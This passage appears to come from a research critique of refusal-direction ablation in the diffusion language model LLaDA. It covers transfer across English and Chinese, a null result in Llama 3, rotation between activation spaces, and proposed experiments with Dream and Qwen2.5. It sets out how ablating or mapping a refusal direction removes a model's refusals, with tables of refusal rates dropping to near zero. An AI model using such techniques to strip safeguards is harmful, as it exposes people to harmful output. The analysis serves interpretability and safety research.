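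## Whether the direction carries over between languages and model types

LLaDA's refusal vector came from English prompts, and the main experiment tested it on English prompts, so it might depend on how English speakers word harmful requests. To check, Shnaidman and colleagues repeated the ablation across English and Chinese, the two human languages that dominate LLaDA's training data. They also ablated LLaDA's vector in an autoregressive model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ablating the vector worked across the two languages but had no effect in Llama 3.

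### English and Chinese in LLaDA

The team translated the 100 JailbreakBench requests into Chinese with NLLB-200, a machine translation model, and ablated the English vector while LLaDA responded to them. For the reverse test, the team translated the training and validation prompts into Chinese, used them to select a new vector, and ablated it while LLaDA responded to the original English requests. The last row of the table repeats the main experiment's results for comparison.

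| Vector | Test prompts | Keyword refusal rate | Guard safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Chinese | 97 → 1 | 99 → 31 |
| Chinese | English | 86 → 3 | 100 → 9 |
| English | English | 97 → 0 | 99 → 16 |

The English and Chinese vectors each stopped nearly all stock refusals in the other language. On English requests, the Chinese vector left fewer safe responses than the English vector (9 versus 16). This difference is significant at the 5% level only if at most one prompt got a safe response with the Chinese vector but not with the English one.

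The English and Chinese baselines for the unmodified LLaDA may be swapped in the language test. Its rates on the English requests were 97 and 99 in the main experiment, but the language test lists 86 and 100 for those requests and 97 and 99 for the Chinese ones. A swap would barely affect the conclusion, since the drops are large either way.

The scoring of the Chinese responses is a bigger problem. All twelve phrases on the team's refusal list are in English, and the paper doesn't explain how the team used them to score Chinese replies. Matching Chinese text against English phrases would have given a baseline refusal rate near zero, so LLaDA may have refused in English, or the team may have translated the replies or the list. After ablation, at least 30 responses were safe but contained no listed phrase, and some of these could be refusals in Chinese. The guard safety rate is more informative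 here, although the paper doesn't report how accurate Llama Guard 2 is on Chinese text.

The team also reports no result for the Chinese vector on Chinese prompts. The English vector left 31% of responses to the Chinese requests safe, but without that comparison it is unclear whether the English vector works less well in Chinese or the requests were faulty. A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and the team doesn't report checking translation quality.

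The translated prompts cover the same topics as the originals, so a vector that partly encoded the difference between topics like hacking and cooking would still carry over. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the vector depends on English wording, but it doesn't show whether the vector encodes refusal, subject matter or both.

The paper doesn't report the cosine similarity between the most effective English and Chinese vectors. They came from nearby layers and similar template positions, but this doesn't show that they point the same way, since two vectors from the same layer and token can be perpendicular.

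Shnaidman and colleagues also used the logit lens to read LLaDA's intermediate activations as predicted tokens. For both English and Chinese prompts, many of the top predictions in the intermediate layers were in Chinese script, and the predictions returned to the prompt's script near the output. The team calls this analysis "purely descriptive". The results fit the idea that LLaDA processes both languages in a shared form, but they don't isolate refusal or show that the shared form makes the vector carry over between languages.

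### The same result in autoregressive models

Refusal directions also carry over between languages in autoregressive models. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 572 harmful requests per language. Ablating an English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in every language in which the models normally refuse. German, Chinese and Thai directions worked too, typically bringing compliance close to 90% or higher.

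This study avoided some of the problems in the LLaDA test. It checked translations by translating them back into English, and it translated the models' responses into English before a classifier judged them. It also compared the vectors themselves and found they were approximately parallel across languages.

Yoruba was an exception because the models often failed to refuse harmful requests even before ablation. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of them in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Even so, ablating the English vector in Gemma 2 9B raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so the refusals that did occur seem to depend on much the same direction.

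The study also found that a shared direction doesn't guarantee equally reliable refusals. In Llama-3.1 8B, a score for how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate into clusters was 0.50 in English but 0.23 in Chinese. The clusters can therefore differ in the same direction in both languages but overlap more in Chinese.

This kind of transfer is thus not unique to diffusion models, and the LLaDA result suggests that it also occurs with bidirectional attention. In every case, the same weights process both languages, so the same coordinates can have the same meaning in both. This reasoning doesn't apply to a vector taken from one model and used in another, because the two models don't share weights.

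### LLaDA's vector in Llama 3

Ablating LLaDA's best vector at every layer and position of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not measurably change the keyword refusal rate or the guard safety rate. The subtraction is mathematically possible because both models' residual streams have 4,096 dimensions.

Shnaidman and colleagues conclude from this that the direction is specific to masked diffusion models and that representations of safety constraints depend on architecture. But the experiment can't support that conclusion, because the same vector could fail in a model that differs from LLaDA only in its coordinates.

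To see why, suppose someone rotates every activation in Llama 3's residual stream by the same matrix Q, then adjusts all the weight matrices that read from or write to the stream to compensate. Llama 3 also normalises activations, but once the learned scale factors are folded into the neighbouring weights, this step depends only on an activation's length, which rotation preserves. The rotated copy therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, but its refusal direction is Qv, where v is the original's refusal direction.

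Take the two-dimensional example in which the difference in means is (3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn changes the difference to (−4, 3), whose component along v is

0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0

Ablating v in the rotated copy removes none of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between v and Qv would typically be about 1/64, so ablation would leave about 99.98% of the signal (1 − 1/4,096). Llama 3's refusal vector would therefore fail in a rotated copy of Llama 3, even though the copy behaves exactly like the original.

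There is no reason to expect separately trained models to have the same coordinates, though they also differ by more than a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared copies of Pythia-70m, a small autoregressive model, trained from different random seeds. The best-fitting rotations between their residual streams were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Fitting a rotation to unrelated data could also give a random-looking result, so this doesn't prove that a rotation relates the models. The paper has better evidence from a much smaller transformer. Without a rotation, one copy's activations predicted another's less accurately than simply predicting the average, but with one they explained 96.5% to 98.7% of the variance.

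LLaDA's vector is probably close to an arbitrary direction in Llama 3, so the null result suggests that ablating an arbitrary direction leaves Llama 3's refusals intact. But the test covered only one direction, in a different model, so it can't replace the missing random-direction control in LLaDA.

### Autoregressive pairs and learned maps

Shnaidman and colleagues left out two controls that would help interpret the null result. One is to move a raw vector between two autoregressive models. If that also fails, we can infer little about diffusion from the failure between LLaDA and Llama 3. The other is to learn a map between the activation spaces of LLaDA and Llama 3 and use it to translate the vector before ablating it.

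*Polymorphism Is Rotation* suggests that a raw vector would probably also fail to transfer between two autoregressive models, because a different random seed seems to be enough to change a model's coordinates. This is an inference from activations, and a test with refusal vectors would be more direct. LLaDA and Llama 3 also differ in training data, objective and attention, so the null result would be unsurprising even if they represented refusal in the same way.

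Learned maps have transferred refusal vectors between autoregressive models of different sizes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learned an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A refusal-removing vector mapped from either model worked about as well in the other as that model's own vector, although each measurement used only 15 samples. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned maps for 42 pairings of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and these maps also transferred steering vectors, including one for refusal. Each layer of one model corresponded best to a band of neighbouring layers in the other, so anyone mapping between LLaDA and Llama 3 shouldn't assume that layer 23 in one matches layer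 23 in the other.

### A refusal direction outside transformers

The most direct evidence against the architectural explanation comes from models that share even less with transformers than LLaDA does. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, moved refusal directions from transformers to state-space models, which pass information along the text by updating a running state instead of using attention. They collected activations aᵢ from one model and bᵢ from the other on the same prompts, then found the rotation Q that minimises

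Σ ‖Q aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Multiplying the source model's refusal direction by Q gives its counterpart in the target. The table shows how often the target models gave harmful answers before and after removing a direction mapped from Llama-3.1 8B. The random direction went through the same map.

| Target model and site | Before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
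|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Llama's direction worked about as well in Falcon-Mamba as Falcon-Mamba's own direction, which raised the rate to 41.5%. The RWKV-6 result is less convincing because the random direction also had a large effect. Zamba2's attention output shows only a small change. Bosco and Srinivasan cite the LLaDA result as a case of copying a direction without aligning the two activation spaces.

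A rotation can turn any single direction onto any other, and in 4,096 dimensions it has more than 8 million adjustable parameters. Their argument that a rotation, unlike a more flexible map, can't invent a refusal direction in the target is therefore too strong. They also fitted their maps to harmful and harmless prompts, so the fit rewards lining up the same contrast that they then test. Their experiments with held-out categories of harm make this less worrying. When they left the hardest category out, a harm detector carried over from a transformer scored 0.75, against 0.78 for the target's own detector (0.5 would be chance).

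Fitting the map to everyday prompts would be a cleaner design, because the map would be less likely to learn the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Sudakov and colleagues did this with LIMA, a small set of general instructions and conversations.

These results weaken the inference from LLaDA's null result, but they don't settle the question for diffusion models. Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 lack attention but still generate text from left to right, one token at a time. LLaDA uses attention without a causal mask and is trained to fill in masked tokens. A refusal representation could stay the same in models without attention and still differ in a model trained on masked text.

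Researchers could test whether the refusal direction carries over between LLaDA and Llama 3 by repeating the LLaDA experiment with a mapping between the two models' activations. They would run both models on the same everyday prompts, fit a rotation between their activations at the last template token, use it to map LLaDA's vector into Llama 3, and ablate the result there. They should also map Llama 3's vector into LLaDA and ablate it there. Repeating the procedure with two separately trained autoregressive models would show how well it works without diffusion.

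If a rotated vector only partly worked, the restriction to rotations might be the cause. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found that rotations recovered only 81% to 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map across several kinds of model, including language models. A rotated vector might therefore be somewhat weaker than one from a less restricted map, even between two autoregressive models. If LLaDA's vector failed after both kinds of map while the autoregressive control succeeded, that would be real evidence that the two types of model represent refusal differently.

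### Why Dream offers a cleaner test

Dream avoids much of the coordinate problem because its training started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two models initially had identical coordinates. Diffusion training then changed the weights but didn't require rotating the whole activation space, so the raw vectors may still be comparable.

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied what diffusion training does to such a model's internal mechanisms. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with the base version of Dream, and Llama-2 7B with DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model trained from Llama-2 7B. For each task, they estimated how much every connection between components contributes to the correct answer, then kept the 1,000 most important connections in each model. They used only examples that both models in a pair answered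 correctly.

Two of the tasks depend mostly on earlier text. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the greater-than task, it predicts a year that is later than the one in the prompt. The other two tasks depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and in semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

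Kong and colleagues report the overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either set. Two sets of 1,000 connections with an overlap of J share 2,000J/(1 + J) connections, which gives the counts below. The centre is the average layer of the important components, weighted by their contribution.

| Task | Shared connections, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Centre, Qwen2.5 → Dream | Shared connections, Llama-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Centre, Llama-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
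|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In both pairs, the computation moved to much earlier layers on the two tasks that depend on the whole sequence, but moved less or slightly later on the other two. The number of shared connections follows a less regular pattern. Qwen2.5 and Dream share more connections on semantic infilling than on the indirect-object task, even though the centre of the computation moved by about ten layers.

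On the indirect-object task, removing the connections shared by Qwen2.5 and Dream reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of other important connections left it at about 92%.

The overlap also supports the idea that Dream keeps some of Qwen2.5's coordinates, since the two models evidently use some of the same numbered components for the same tasks. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, so two separately trained models would have no reason to use, for example, the fifth head of layer 20 for the same purpose.

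Refusal probably resembles the tasks that depend on earlier text, because the request comes before the response and usually contains all the information needed to refuse. If so, Dream should keep much of Qwen2.5's refusal mechanism. But Kong and colleagues did not study refusal, and their results concern connections rather than directions. Dream could have the same refusal direction with different components writing to it, or the same components writing along a different direction.

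*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial overlap between the safety-related neurons of Qwen2.5 and those of two diffusion models that started from it, Dream and Fast-dLLM. Nobody appears to have compared the refusal direction of a diffusion model with that of the model it started from.

Dream started from the base version of Qwen2.5, which Qwen's developers had not yet trained to refuse. The chat versions of Dream and Qwen2.5 therefore learned most of their refusal behaviour separately, from different data. Any difference between their refusal directions could come from this later training rather than from diffusion.

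Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, give some reason to expect agreement anyway. They gave the same base model its safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Across jailbreak prompts, the two versions' rates of failing to refuse had a correlation of 0.984. For base models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. The base model thus strongly influences the result of later safety training. But both versions learned from the same safety data, and neither had anything like Dream's 0.6 trillion tokens of diffusion training.

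A good test would therefore apply the same safety training to the base versions of both Qwen2.5 and Dream. It would also train a second copy of Qwen2.5 with a different order of examples, to show how much two refusal directions differ without any diffusion training. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Compute the difference in means at the same layers and post-instruction tokens in all three models, using the same prompts and template, and compare the directions by their cosines.
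2. Ablate each model's raw vector in the other two, and compare the effect with that of the model's own vector and of random directions.
3. Fit a rotation between Qwen2.5 and Dream on everyday prompts, then repeat the ablations with rotated vectors.

If Dream's raw vector worked in Qwen2.5 about as well as the second copy's vector did, the refusal direction would have carried over despite the switch to bidirectional attention and masked training. If only the rotated vector worked, diffusion training would have changed the coordinates but kept a corresponding direction. If both the raw and rotated vectors failed while the second copy's vector worked, the change to diffusion would be the likely cause, although the 0.6 trillion tokens of extra data could also contribute. Continuing Qwen2.5's autoregressive training on the same data would separate the two causes.

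Success in Dream wouldn't show that LLaDA, which did not start from an autoregressive model, represents refusal in the same way.
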